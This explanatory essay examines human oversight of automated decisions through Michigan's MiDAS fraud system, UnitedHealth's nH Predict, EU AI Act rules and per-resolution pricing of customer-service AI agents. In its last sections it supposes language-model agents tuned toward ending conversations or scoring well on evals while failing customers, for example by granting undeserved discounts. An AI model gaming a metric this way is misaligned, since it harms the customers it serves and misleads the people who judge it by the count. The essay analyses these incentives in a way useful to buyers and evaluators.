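Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013 to replace a 30-year-old mainframe. Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) lists its goals as better customer service, more accurate data, stronger security and privacy, and lower operating costs. MiDAS also decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). It was mainly rule-based, applying conditions people had written in advance rather than learning from past cases.

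Fraud requires intent, which no database records. MiDAS therefore relied on a proxy, a mismatch between two records followed by an unsatisfactory reply. A federal appeals court described the process in its 2019 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. The case had not gone to trial, so the court took the claimants' allegations as true:

1. MiDAS compared a claimant's reports with other records, such as those from employers, and flagged any conflict.
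2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account that the person had stopped checking.
3. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, or gave certain answers, it issued a finding of fraud.
4. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

One rule spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses the job, and truthfully reports no income for the remaining eight. The employer truthfully reports $6,500 for the quarter, which averages $500 a week over 13 weeks. The worker appears to have hidden $500 in each of the eight weeks. If benefits were $300 a week, the worker could owe $2,400 plus a penalty of $9,600. An agency employee who asked the employer for weekly figures would have cleared the worker.

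Claimants could appeal to a judge, but this check came late. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog peaked at more than 26,000 appeals in April 2015. In cases that did not involve fraud, judges sided with the agency only 21% of the time. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the agency may have been right more often across all its decisions. A second audit in 2016 found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud. Without that explanation, claimants would struggle to know what evidence to bring.

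### What the agency found when it checked

In 2017, the agency finished re-examining fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share it reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of 22,427 automated findings had put the error rate at 93%, a figure that is still widely quoted. Either rate is high enough to show that the rules did not identify fraud, but both measure errors among the people MiDAS accused, not among everyone who claimed benefits.

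In the second row, roughly 9,900 wrong findings got through even though a person had been involved. The lower error rate suggests that people helped, but the agency did not assign cases at random, so employees may have handled a different kind of case.

The agency said in fall 2015 that employees would begin double-checking the system's findings. In July 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and that October the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

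An agency still has to look for fraud. By December 2023, a crackdown had led to charges against 162 people and 90 convictions, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023). A prosecutor has to prove intent, a step MiDAS skipped. The agency also said it would replace its outdated computer system.

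### A prediction that became a target

Medicare is the US public insurance program for people over 65 and some people with disabilities. Private insurers offer an alternative called Medicare Advantage, and many of them hire naviHealth to manage care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth for this in July 2019 and bought the company in May 2020.

NaviHealth's tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing home by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of six million earlier patients in a database. In a 2023 series that appears on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT investigated the tool's use, drawing on internal documents and interviews with former employees, most of them anonymous.

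Several former employees told STAT that the tool was helpful and that the problem was how managers used it. Internal documents set a 2022 goal for care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days, and the company tightened this to less than 1% for 2023. The goal applied to a coordinator's patients as a group, so if the tool predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays could exceed that by less than one day.

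That 1% allowance is small compared with one patient's needs. A nursing-home association described a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days who was due to receive intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. To offset those 16 days, a coordinator would need other patients with about 1,600 predicted days in total, all leaving exactly on schedule. At 17 days each, that would take 94 patients.

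The 2023 goal also counted "short stays," including those of patients who quickly returned to the hospital. If a patient with a predicted stay of 17 days goes back to the hospital on day 5, the coordinator's total falls by 12 days. A bad outcome for the patient could therefore help the coordinator meet the goal.

Even if the predictions were right on average, coordinators could miss the goal by chance. If individual stays varied around the predictions with a standard deviation of six days, a coordinator with 48 patients leaving each month, after an average of 17 days, would overshoot the predictions by more than 1% in about four months out of ten. STAT obtained a presentation that tracked employees against the goal month by month.

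Monitoring stays had a reasonable purpose. Nursing homes have sometimes kept patients longer than necessary because they were paid to, and most patients prefer to go home, where the risk of infection is lower. Comparing stays with predictions could reveal a coordinator who forgets to arrange home care. But a past patient's stay also depends on family support and ability to pay, as Ziad Obermeyer, who studied the hospital risk score, told STAT. A prediction based on such stays reflects how long patients usually stayed, and a particular patient may need longer.

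### What UnitedHealth disputes

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2026) argues that nH Predict in practice dictates decisions that the company promised to leave to medical professionals. UnitedHealth Group denies this in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), supported by sworn statements from two naviHealth managers.

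| Issue | What STAT's documents and interviews indicate | What the plaintiffs allege | What the company says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ends coverage | Doctors decide, but some deferred to the prediction | Staff may not depart from the prediction | Only doctors deny care, using Medicare's criteria and without relying on nH Predict |
| Staff goals | Within 3% of predicted days in 2022, under 1% in 2023 | The company disciplines or fires staff who depart from the prediction | The 1% goal uses companywide data and is one of several measures |
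| Timing of reviews | Managers told coordinators to time reviews for discharge on the predicted date | The prediction replaces individual assessment | The tool helps set review dates, but coordinators make the final choice |

The documents are strong evidence that the goals existed, but the evidence on how managers enforced them is weaker. Amber Lynch, a former coordinator, said she was fired partly for missing the goal and partly for missing paperwork deadlines. The company says a missed goal only led supervisors to look more closely at the reasons.

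The most disputed claim is that doctors did not rely on the tool. In 2019, a naviHealth doctor cited a predicted stay of 16.6 days when asserting that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a broken shoulder, no longer qualified for coverage. A judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". The doctor's use of the prediction contradicts the company's general account, but it can't show how doctors treated UnitedHealth's own members, because Walter had a different insurer and the decision came before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth.

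The plaintiffs also point to a rise in UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay, from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. These figures, from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), fit the plaintiffs' account but do not isolate the effect of nH Predict. UnitedHealth notes that the Senate investigation also covered other tools, and that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals.

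The plaintiffs say that more than 80% of the prior authorization denials that patients appealed were reversed. Since few patients appeal, the error rate among all denials could be much lower. Even a reversal might bring only a few more days of coverage. STAT reports that a former coordinator had to request new records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the company could begin another review.

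### The lawsuit in 2026

In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. Those two claims concern a sentence in UnitedHealth's insurance documents: "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". As an oversight provision, this sentence specifies who decides, but not how much time they have, what they see or how the company judges their work.

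In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about what its developers intended nH Predict to do and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgment (*Order*, 2026). The company must also produce its internal AI Review Board's reviews of the tool, but not the source code or underlying data. The developers' goals may be more useful than the code for studying how the company scoped the tool.

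UnitedHealth argued that the coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny coverage. The court disagreed and ordered the company to produce them. The ruling concerned access to evidence and did not settle whether the measures influenced any denial.

The case was still in pretrial in August. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) had reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the plaintiffs can represent a wider class of patients. On August 10, UnitedHealth Group (2026) asked to add the filed-rate defense, which generally bars customers from challenging in court a price that a regulator has accepted. It is relevant because the plaintiffs want damages based partly on the premiums they paid. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken (2026) objected that the company could have raised the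 defense much earlier.

### Why agreement is a poor way to judge a reviewer

A reviewer is useful when the tool is wrong, and can correct its errors only by disagreeing with it. Suppose a tool is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and a skilled reviewer can spot 15 of those errors. If the employer allows disagreement in only three cases, the reviewer can correct at most three errors, and at least 17 remain. More generally, if the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases and reviewers may disagree in a share *k*, at least *e* − *k* of the final decisions will be wrong, however skilled the reviewers are.

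A manager who sees reviewers agree with a tool 97% of the time can't tell whether the tool is excellent or the reviewers have stopped challenging it. If the company treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, pressure on reviewers to agree will make the tool look more accurate.

NaviHealth's goal was looser than a limit on disagreements because coordinators could offset one patient's longer stay with another's early departure. That would have been harmless if the second patient had recovered quickly, but the goal also gave coordinators a reason to hurry other patients out to make up for the first one's longer stay.

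Under the company's rule, coordinators may approve care but not deny it, so a nurse who sees a problem can extend coverage without a doctor. Former employees said instead that coordinators asked for more time and were usually refused. Even if the company's sworn account is accurate, a coordinator who fears missing the goal may never use the power to approve.

The pressure can reach the doctor through the case file. Coordinators assemble the medical records and decide whether to argue for more care. If they stop arguing, even a doctor with no goal to meet will see a weaker case. UnitedHealth has offered evidence that it does not base doctors' pay on how many requests they approve or deny. That is a sensible safeguard, but it does not prevent the case file from being weakened before the doctor sees it.

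### What a workable provision specifies

The table shows what an insurer could write for nursing-home reviews. The numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Authority | A coordinator can extend a stay without a manager's approval. Only a doctor can end coverage. |
| Time | The doctor has at least 20 minutes for each case. |
| Workload | No doctor decides more than 20 cases a day. Coverage continues for anyone whose case has to wait. |
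| Information | The doctor sees the patient's records, the coordinator's notes, and the range of stays among similar patients. |
| Measure of justified overrides | Each quarter, independent clinicians judge 200 cases without knowing the predicted date or the decision. |

The time allowed for each case has to fit the reviewer's workload. Twenty cases at 20 minutes each take six hours and 40 minutes, nearly a full working day. One naviHealth coordinator, who had 27 patients and as many as 40 in one recent week, told STAT that it was impossible to process every case correctly. UnitedHealth says naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 full-time-equivalent doctors, but we can't tell from that ratio alone how many decisions each doctor makes in a day.

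The rule about waiting cases prevents delay from counting against the patient. MiDAS, by contrast, treated a missing reply as grounds for a fraud finding. A better rule would have sent the case to an employee, who could call the claimant.

Showing a range of stays would make it easier for doctors to justify disagreeing with the prediction. A doctor who allows 24 days appears to depart from the evidence if the screen shows only "17 days," but the decision looks ordinary if the screen shows that half of similar patients stayed between 12 and 25 days. One naviHealth training document instead told coordinators to answer a nursing home's objections with "Why would this patient be any different?"

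The last row replaces agreement with a measure of whether reviewers disagree with the tool when they should. Suppose the independent clinicians find that the tool was wrong in 30 of the 200 cases. If the reviewers had overridden it in 24 of those, they caught 80% of its errors. The clinicians also need to check the other 170, because a reviewer who always overrode the tool would catch every error. The clinicians' judgment is only a proxy for what patients needed, so the insurer should also track falls and returns to the hospital.

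### Deriving the rules from responsibility gaps

*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for working out such rules before a system goes into use. The paper defines a responsibility gap as a situation where nobody can properly answer for what an AI system does. The method is designed for generative AI, but its four steps also work for a prediction tool like nH Predict.

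To describe the system, the analyst asks how often people can intervene and how much of the system's reasoning they can see, and adds other relevant facts. NaviHealth's staff enter a patient's details and receive a prediction. The company has not disclosed exactly where its comparison data came from or which kinds of patients it includes. Control and transparency are therefore both low, and the stakes for patients are high. Mao and colleagues call this pattern "autonomous generation".

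For each human role, the analyst records what authority people have, how they interact with the system, and working conditions such as expertise and workload. At NaviHealth, coordinators and doctors both review individual cases, while managers monitor the overall results. Coordinators have large caseloads and a length-of-stay goal, and doctors depend partly on the coordinators' notes.

To match people to the system, the method provides a table of likely gaps for each combination of human role and system type. For someone who reviews an autonomous system's output, the likely problem is an "accountability gap," in which the person formally approves a result without the power to change it. Former coordinators described a similar position. For someone who monitors the whole process, it is an "ownership gap," in which several people share responsibility and nobody accepts it. At naviHealth, a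 coordinator could say that doctors decide, a doctor could blame incomplete notes, and a manager could say that the goal applied only to totals.

**Write requirements that close the gaps.** The analyst states a goal, assigns it to someone, identifies what could prevent that person from achieving it, and writes a rule to remove the obstacle. For nH Predict, the result might be:

- Goal: every decision to end coverage reflects the patient's own condition.
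- Person responsible: the doctor.
- Obstacle: coordinators may leave out reasons for a longer stay because extra days hurt their performance record.
- Rule for managers: they must not use the difference between actual and predicted stays to evaluate anyone who prepares or decides cases.
- Rule for the system: it must show the doctor the coordinator's recommendation before the predicted date.

The method works here only because the second step included the length-of-stay goal. Working conditions are an optional addition to the core analysis, and Mao and colleagues leave them blank in their own example for both the paralegal and the senior lawyer, who use AI to review contracts. One resulting rule requires the paralegal to verify that every AI suggestion has adequate evidence, but doesn't specify how long this should take. An analyst who followed the example closely could miss both a staff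 target and an impossible workload.

MiDAS shows another weakness of the method, which finds gaps by pairing the system with each human role. If nobody has a role, there are no pairs to examine, so an analyst would first have to notice that a reviewer was missing and add one.

Mao and colleagues tested the method with 24 people, 17 of them computer science students, on two medical documentation scenarios. Independent experts rated the resulting requirements higher than those from a standard approach on six of seven measures. Participants' own ratings are less convincing because the questionnaire had them agree or disagree that the new approach was better, which tends to encourage agreement. The study measured the quality of the written requirements and did not test whether they led to better decisions.

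### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must aim to limit risks from using the system as intended and from foreseeable misuse. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

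Article 26 also requires organizations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These duties now begin in December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems.

Neither article sets a maximum workload or forbids staff targets tied to a system's predictions. A regulator could still argue that an employee who risks dismissal for disagreeing with the system lacks real authority. The Act might not apply to MiDAS at all, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A government that relied on the Act alone could therefore let software accuse people of fraud without requiring anyone to review the accusations.

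### When human review makes decisions worse

Reviewers who are free to disagree with a system may still not improve its results. The doctors who reviewed the hospital risk score did little to correct it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He warns that requiring human review can make a flawed system seem acceptable, and argues that agencies should have to show that the review works before they use the system.

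*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining them helped more when people were better at the task than the AI was. An experiment may not reproduce the knowledge and responsibility of a nurse who has met the patient, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

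A calculation helps explain the result. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of a tool's errors but overrides 10% of its correct answers. If the tool is wrong in 30 of 200 cases, the reviewer corrects 24 errors and introduces 17, which reduces the total from 30 to 23. If a better tool is wrong in only four cases, the same reviewer corrects about three errors and introduces about 20, which raises the total from four to about 20. If *e* is the tool's error rate, *d* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct answers the reviewer wrongly overrides, review reduces the number of errors only if *de* > *f*(1 − *e*).

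This counts every error equally, which would be wrong for fraud accusations. It also assumes that the reviewer can change any decision. If Michigan had let employees cancel a fraud finding but not create one, they could not have accused anyone whom MiDAS had cleared. Of every 100 people MiDAS accused, about 85 were accused wrongly. A reviewer with the same skill would have cleared 68 of those 85 and let one or two guilty people go.

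## Customer-service agents and the definition of a resolved conversation

In Michigan and at naviHealth, the organization decided whether a person would review a case, whereas in customer service the customer usually has to ask for a person. Many companies now let a language-model agent answer first, and count a conversation as a success if it ends without a human employee getting involved.

The number of conversations that end without an employee is a success metric, but it can become the agent's objective. Suppose a team repeatedly tests two versions of an agent's instructions and keeps the one that scores higher on this count. After enough rounds, the team will have an agent that is good at ending conversations, even if its instructions still tell it to help the customer. If the vendor charges for each such conversation, its income also depends on the count.

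### Klarna's first month

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. After one month, Klarna (2024) published its results.

| Klarna's figure | What an outsider would still need to know |
|---|---|
| 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats | How many of them the assistant passed to an employee |
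| The work of 700 full-time agents | How Klarna calculated this |
| Under 2 minutes to resolve an errand, down from 11 | Whether the assistant received easier questions |
| 25% fewer repeat inquiries | How many customers gave up instead of asking again |
| Customer satisfaction on par with human agents | How many customers gave a rating, and after what kind of question |
| An estimated $40 million improvement in 2024 profit | How much of it depended on having fewer staff |

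OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page promoting the project, repeats these figures, so it does not confirm them independently.

The comparison with 700 human agents is hard to reproduce. At 160 hours a month each, 700 agents work 6.72 million minutes, or about 2.9 minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations, but customers had previously needed 11 minutes. The figures are consistent if each agent handled about four chats at once, or if many of the assistant's conversations would have taken an agent very little time.

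The conversations Klarna's assistant "has had" may include some that ended with an employee. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tried the assistant in 2024 and found that it recited the company's documents accurately and then quickly passed him to a person. "It acts basically as a filter to get to customer support," he wrote, according to Fortune (2025). One person's test can't show how often this happened.

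The drop in repeat inquiries is the most informative of Klarna's figures because it depends on what customers did after the conversation. A customer with an unexplained charge has a good reason to come back if the assistant didn't help.

### What changed at Klarna in 2025

In a May 2025 interview, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how the company organized its customer service, and that the result was lower quality (The Star, *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). This is an unusually direct admission by an executive that his company had judged a system by the wrong measure.

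It is less clear what had become worse. Klarna had also outsourced more of its operations during leaner years, and Siemiatkowski later talked about investing in the quality of human support. He may have been criticizing the outsourced service as much as the assistant, which Klarna said had satisfied customers as well as human agents did.

Fortune reports that Klarna's return to human agents began with a pilot of two freelancers, who could work remotely and choose their own hours. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped freelancers would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna hired through other companies. The plan therefore changed which people would answer customers without requiring the assistant to do less. When headlines called the plan a retreat from AI, he replied that Klarna was giving AI more customer service work (OODA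 Loop's *Klarna CEO*).

Siemiatkowski also promised that there would always be "a human if you want". A month later, according to Semafor's *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski’s blunt truths about Klarna’s AI-first future*, he predicted that contact with a real person would become "a VIP thing" for which customers might pay extra. A team writing rules for the assistant would need to know which statement to follow, since they lead to different answers when a customer who hasn't paid extra asks for a person.

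Siemiatkowski said on an earnings call that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). In February 2026, Klarna announced that its headcount had fallen 49% since 2022 while revenue had grown 104%. Those figures cover the whole company, and the headcount probably excludes outsourced agents, so they are of little use for judging customer service. Klarna has since announced a personal assistant for tasks such as returns and restaurant bookings (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). Despite the similar name, it is a different product from the 2024 service assistant.

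Klarna's experience is good evidence that its chief executive came to think the company had put too much weight on cost. It does little to show that the assistant failed, because the company kept expanding its use.

### Disputed call volumes at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, an AI system that answers phone calls. The bank's stated goal was to make it "easier and faster for customers to get help", according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025). The bank had to reverse the cuts within weeks, and in August it confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the jobs unnecessary.

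The bank and the union disagreed about whether calls had fallen. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports the bank's claim that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union's members said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank would not be open about call volumes (Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*).

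The bank's apology did not settle this dispute, because the bank admitted its mistake about the jobs without accepting the union's account of the calls. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank as saying that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

Both accounts could be true. If customers' calls rose by 3,000 a week for other reasons and the bot handled 2,000 of them, employees would still receive 1,000 more calls than before. The bank could truthfully say that the bot had reduced calls compared with having no bot, while staff saw their workload grow.

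Even if the figure is accurate, 2,000 calls a week seems too few to explain cutting 45 jobs. If the jobs were full-time, at 38 hours a week, they provided 1,710 hours of work, or 51 minutes per call. If employees spent only half their time on the phone, each call would still have to last nearly 26 minutes, which is long for the simple questions a bot can answer. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts, but a manager could have done this calculation before announcing them. The more relevant measure was how many hours of calls remained for employees, including any increase in call length once the bot had taken the easy ones.

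Commonwealth Bank let the 45 employees keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*.

### What vendors count as a resolution

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank could change how they judged their own systems, but when a company buys an agent, the vendor's pricing may define success. Vendors of service software traditionally charged per seat, a fixed fee for each employee who used it. Several now charge per resolution, a fee for each conversation their agent is considered to have resolved.

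Intercom, Zendesk and Salesforce all sell agents this way. Intercom renamed itself Fin, after its agent, in May 2026 (MarTech, *Salesforce acquires Fin, formerly known as Intercom*), but its help pages still use both names. Salesforce agreed in June to buy the company for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026).

The table gives the main rules. Intercom's come from its help pages. Zendesk's are for its advanced messaging agents and come from the March 2026 version of *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. Salesforce's come from *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, in which Prasad Raje, a senior vice president at the company, explained them to Martin.

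| | Intercom | Zendesk | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per resolution | $0.99 | Lower if the buyer commits in advance | $2 |
| The customer goes silent after an answer | Counts | Counts if a language model judges the request resolved | Counts after at least two turns of messages |
| How long the vendor waits | 24 hours when Fin runs on another company's software | 2 hours from the first message, unless the buyer changes it | 2 hours in chat, 10 minutes by phone |
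| The customer reaches an employee | Usually free, with exceptions | Free | Free unless the customer's final feedback is positive |
| The customer comes back later | Intercom removes the charge if it is the same conversation | No deduction listed | No deduction listed |

Intercom calls silence after an answer an "assumed resolution". According to its help page, it charges even when a customer is frustrated with the answer and leaves. Intercom does not charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person. It also does not charge if the customer goes silent after Fin asks a clarifying question, because Fin has not yet given an answer.

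Intercom's rule for customers who stop replying before a transfer is harder to defend. A buyer can set Fin to collect information before it transfers a customer. If a customer asks for a person but doesn't reply when Fin asks for more information, Intercom bills the conversation as resolved. Elsewhere on the same page, Intercom promises that buyers pay nothing if a customer explicitly asks for a human at any point. Its separate rules for companies that use Fin with another vendor's help desk count a conversation as unresolved if the customer asked for a person, and do not include this exception.

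Salesforce's rules also conflict with its advertising. Salesforce tells buyers there is no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". Under the rules Raje described, it charges unless the customer leaves negative feedback or asks for a person. Martin asked about someone who closes the browser tab and goes to a competitor. Raje replied that Salesforce cannot see why a customer closes a tab, and that only the conversation determines whether the inquiry was resolved.

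For Zendesk's advanced agents, a customer's silence alone is not enough to count a conversation as resolved, because a language model also evaluates the conversation. But for some automatic email replies, the listed conditions require only that nobody responds for 72 hours. Zendesk also counts resolutions by conversation rather than by customer, so someone who fails to get help by chat and tries again by email could produce two resolutions.

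Atlassian, another large software company, defines a resolution more strictly in *About customer service agent resolutions*. Its agent must give a complete answer without handing the customer to an employee or creating a task for one, and a language model must classify the conversation as resolved.

These definitions are much more precise than the "value" that MD Anderson agreed to share with IBM, so a buyer can see in advance which failures it will pay for.

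### What 1,000 conversations cost

Suppose a company pays $0.99 per resolution under a rule that counts a conversation as resolved if the customer stops replying. In a month, its agent has 1,000 conversations, and 600 end without the customer reaching an employee. The agent helps 420 of these customers, and the other 180 give up. The remaining 400 customers reach an employee, at a cost to the company of $6 each.

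The company then makes customers answer two more questions before they get the button for reaching an employee. Of the 400 customers who would have reached an employee, 100 now give up.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that end without an employee | 600 | 700 |
| Customers the agent helped | 420 | 420 |
| Customers who gave up | 180 | 280 |
| Vendor's bill | $594 | $693 |
| Bill per customer the agent helped | $1.41 | $1.65 |
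| Cost of employees | $2,400 | $1,800 |
| Total cost | $2,994 | $2,493 |

At first, the vendor reports a resolution rate of 60%, although the agent helped only 42% of customers, and the company pays $178.20 for customers who gave up. After the change, the rate rises to 70%, but the agent helps no more customers than before. A customer who gives up improves the figures, much as a patient's early return to the hospital could help a naviHealth coordinator meet the goal.

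The vendor earns $99 more, but the company saves about five times that amount. A service manager whose budget covers only these costs would have a stronger reason than the vendor to make employees hard to reach. Under a flat monthly fee, the company would save the full $600, so paying per resolution slightly weakens the company's incentive but creates one for the vendor.

The change saves the company $501 when 100 customers give up on their requests, or $5.01 each. If those customers then spend even $10 less with the company on average, the change loses money, but the lost spending appears on neither party's bill.

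Ordinary product testing can produce this result without anyone intending it, which is an example of Goodhart's law. A product team that compares versions of the agent by resolution rate would choose the one that asks extra questions, and might describe the questions as helping the agent understand the problem.

The example shows an incentive, but it is not evidence that any vendor acts on it. Intercom advises buyers to set rules that transfer frustrated customers to a person, although it earns nothing from those conversations. It has a longer-term reason to give this advice, since a buyer whose customers complain may cancel.

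### Why vendors prefer to charge for results

The case for charging per resolution begins with the weaknesses of charging per seat. A company that pays $100 a month for each of its 20 service employees spends $2,000 whether the AI agent helps every customer or none. If the agent works well enough that the company needs fewer employees, the vendor loses revenue.

Charging for every conversation isn't much better. Salesforce also offers a plan at $2 per conversation, which would cost $2,000 for the 1,000 conversations in the example. At $2 per resolution, the same month would cost $1,200 because the buyer wouldn't pay for the 400 conversations its own staff had to finish, and Salesforce would have a reason to reduce that number.

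Several companies make this argument. Stripe, which provides Intercom's billing software, writes that the price reflects the value users receive. Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* concludes that paying for verified resolutions aligns the price with business outcomes. Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* adds that this pricing moves the risk of poor performance from the buyer to the vendor.

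Paying per resolution is an improvement on paying per seat, but it only partly aligns the vendor's interests with the buyer's. A vendor earns $99 if it improves its agent enough to help 100 more customers, and the same $99 if 100 more customers give up. This pricing rewards good work only to the extent that helping a customer is easier for the vendor than discouraging one, or that the buyer can tell the difference. Bill Staikos, a consultant quoted in CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent*, supports the move away from per-seat pricing but asks who decides what "resolved" means when a customer gives up or has to reopen the issue.

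Vendors can also change what they charge for. Intercom now bills $0.99 for some conversations that end with an employee, if the buyer has set up a procedure that finishes with a transfer. An agent that checks an order number and photographs of the damage before transferring a customer saves the employee time, and Intercom argues that charging for such outcomes makes its definition of value more accurate. But if 150 of the 400 transferred customers in the example went through such procedures, the bill would rise by $148.50 even though the agent helped no more customers on its own.

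### Checking the count

A simple remedy, charging only when the customer confirms that the answer helped, would undercount resolutions because satisfied customers also leave without replying. Some Zendesk customers asked for a similar rule in 2024. If one in five of the 420 customers confirmed, the vendor could bill for only 84 resolutions and would have to charge $7.07 for each to earn the original $594. The agent might also start repeatedly asking customers to confirm.

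Zendesk's use of a second language model to check resolutions is a reasonable compromise. Suppose the second model rejects 60% of the conversations in which customers gave up and 5% of those in which the agent helped. The vendor would bill for 399 real resolutions and 72 false ones, a total of $466.29. About 85% of the bill would be for customers who got help, up from 70%.

The checking model can read only the conversation. If an agent says it has issued a refund and the customer thanks it, the conversation looks like a success even if the money never arrives. Zendesk (2026) describes the check as independent because a dedicated model performs it, but Zendesk both runs that model and bills the buyer. A buyer could reasonably ask how often the model's judgments match those of people who know what happened to the customer.

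Intercom's deduction for reopened conversations is more informative than a check of the text because it uses later evidence, but it only applies if the customer returns to the same conversation. If the customer calls the company instead, or starts a new chat a week later, the first charge may remain.

Ratings reveal some of the remaining failures, but only among customers who leave one. Under Salesforce's rules, a conversation with an unhappy customer who leaves no rating costs $2, the same as a conversation with a happy customer.

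Buyers can inspect what they paid for. Intercom lets them open each billed conversation, and in May 2026 Zendesk added a table showing which tickets it had counted. Salesforce can provide full transcripts in a dispute. Raje said the transcripts would verify whether Salesforce had applied its rules correctly, which is narrower than verifying whether the customer got help.

Few figures have been published on the accuracy of resolution counts. In a May 2024 comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, a customer with 14 service employees wrote that Zendesk had counted about 1,300 resolutions in 30 days against an allowance of 210, and that many were false. Robylon (2026), a vendor of AI service software, cites unnamed buyers' estimates that Zendesk's count exceeds measured satisfaction by 15% to 30%. Robylon has a commercial interest in that comparison,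 and satisfaction does not measure whether the agent solved the problem.

Salesforce reports that its agent resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. If Salesforce applied its billing rule, the 70% includes customers who left without saying anything. Futurum Group's 2026 survey of 830 software decision-makers found that 18.7% of enterprises used outcome-based pricing, a measure of adoption rather than of whether the counts are accurate.

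A buyer could make its own estimate by choosing 200 billed conversations at random and checking its existing chat, email and phone records to see whether those customers came back within two weeks. It would also need to contact the customers who never returned, because some will have given up. If 30% of the 200 turned out not to have received help, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. That is precise enough to negotiate a lower price, or a contract that charges only for the share of resolutions that pass the audit.

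The buyer should repeat the audit whenever it or the vendor changes how customers reach a person. In the example, the share of billed customers who had given up rose from 30% to 40% after the company added two questions, while the resolution rate on the vendor's dashboard improved.

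## Agents instructed in words: laboratory guidance and Anthropic's shop experiment

A company that trains a predictive model has to find a recorded outcome for the model to learn to predict, whereas one that deploys a language-model agent can write down what it wants and see the result the same day. A manager can read the instruction without knowing statistics. But written instructions are seldom precise enough to judge an agent by, so the company also needs an evaluation, or eval, a repeatable test made of example tasks and a scoring rule.

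An eval can become the agent's objective, just as a count of resolved conversations can, and requirements that the eval doesn't test can then be neglected. The mix of examples in the eval also matters. Suppose a shop tests its sales agent on 100 conversations, five of which include a request for an undeserved discount. An agent that grants every discount but handles everything else well scores 95%. If 40% of real customers ask for an undeserved discount, the same agent will fail in 40% of its conversations.

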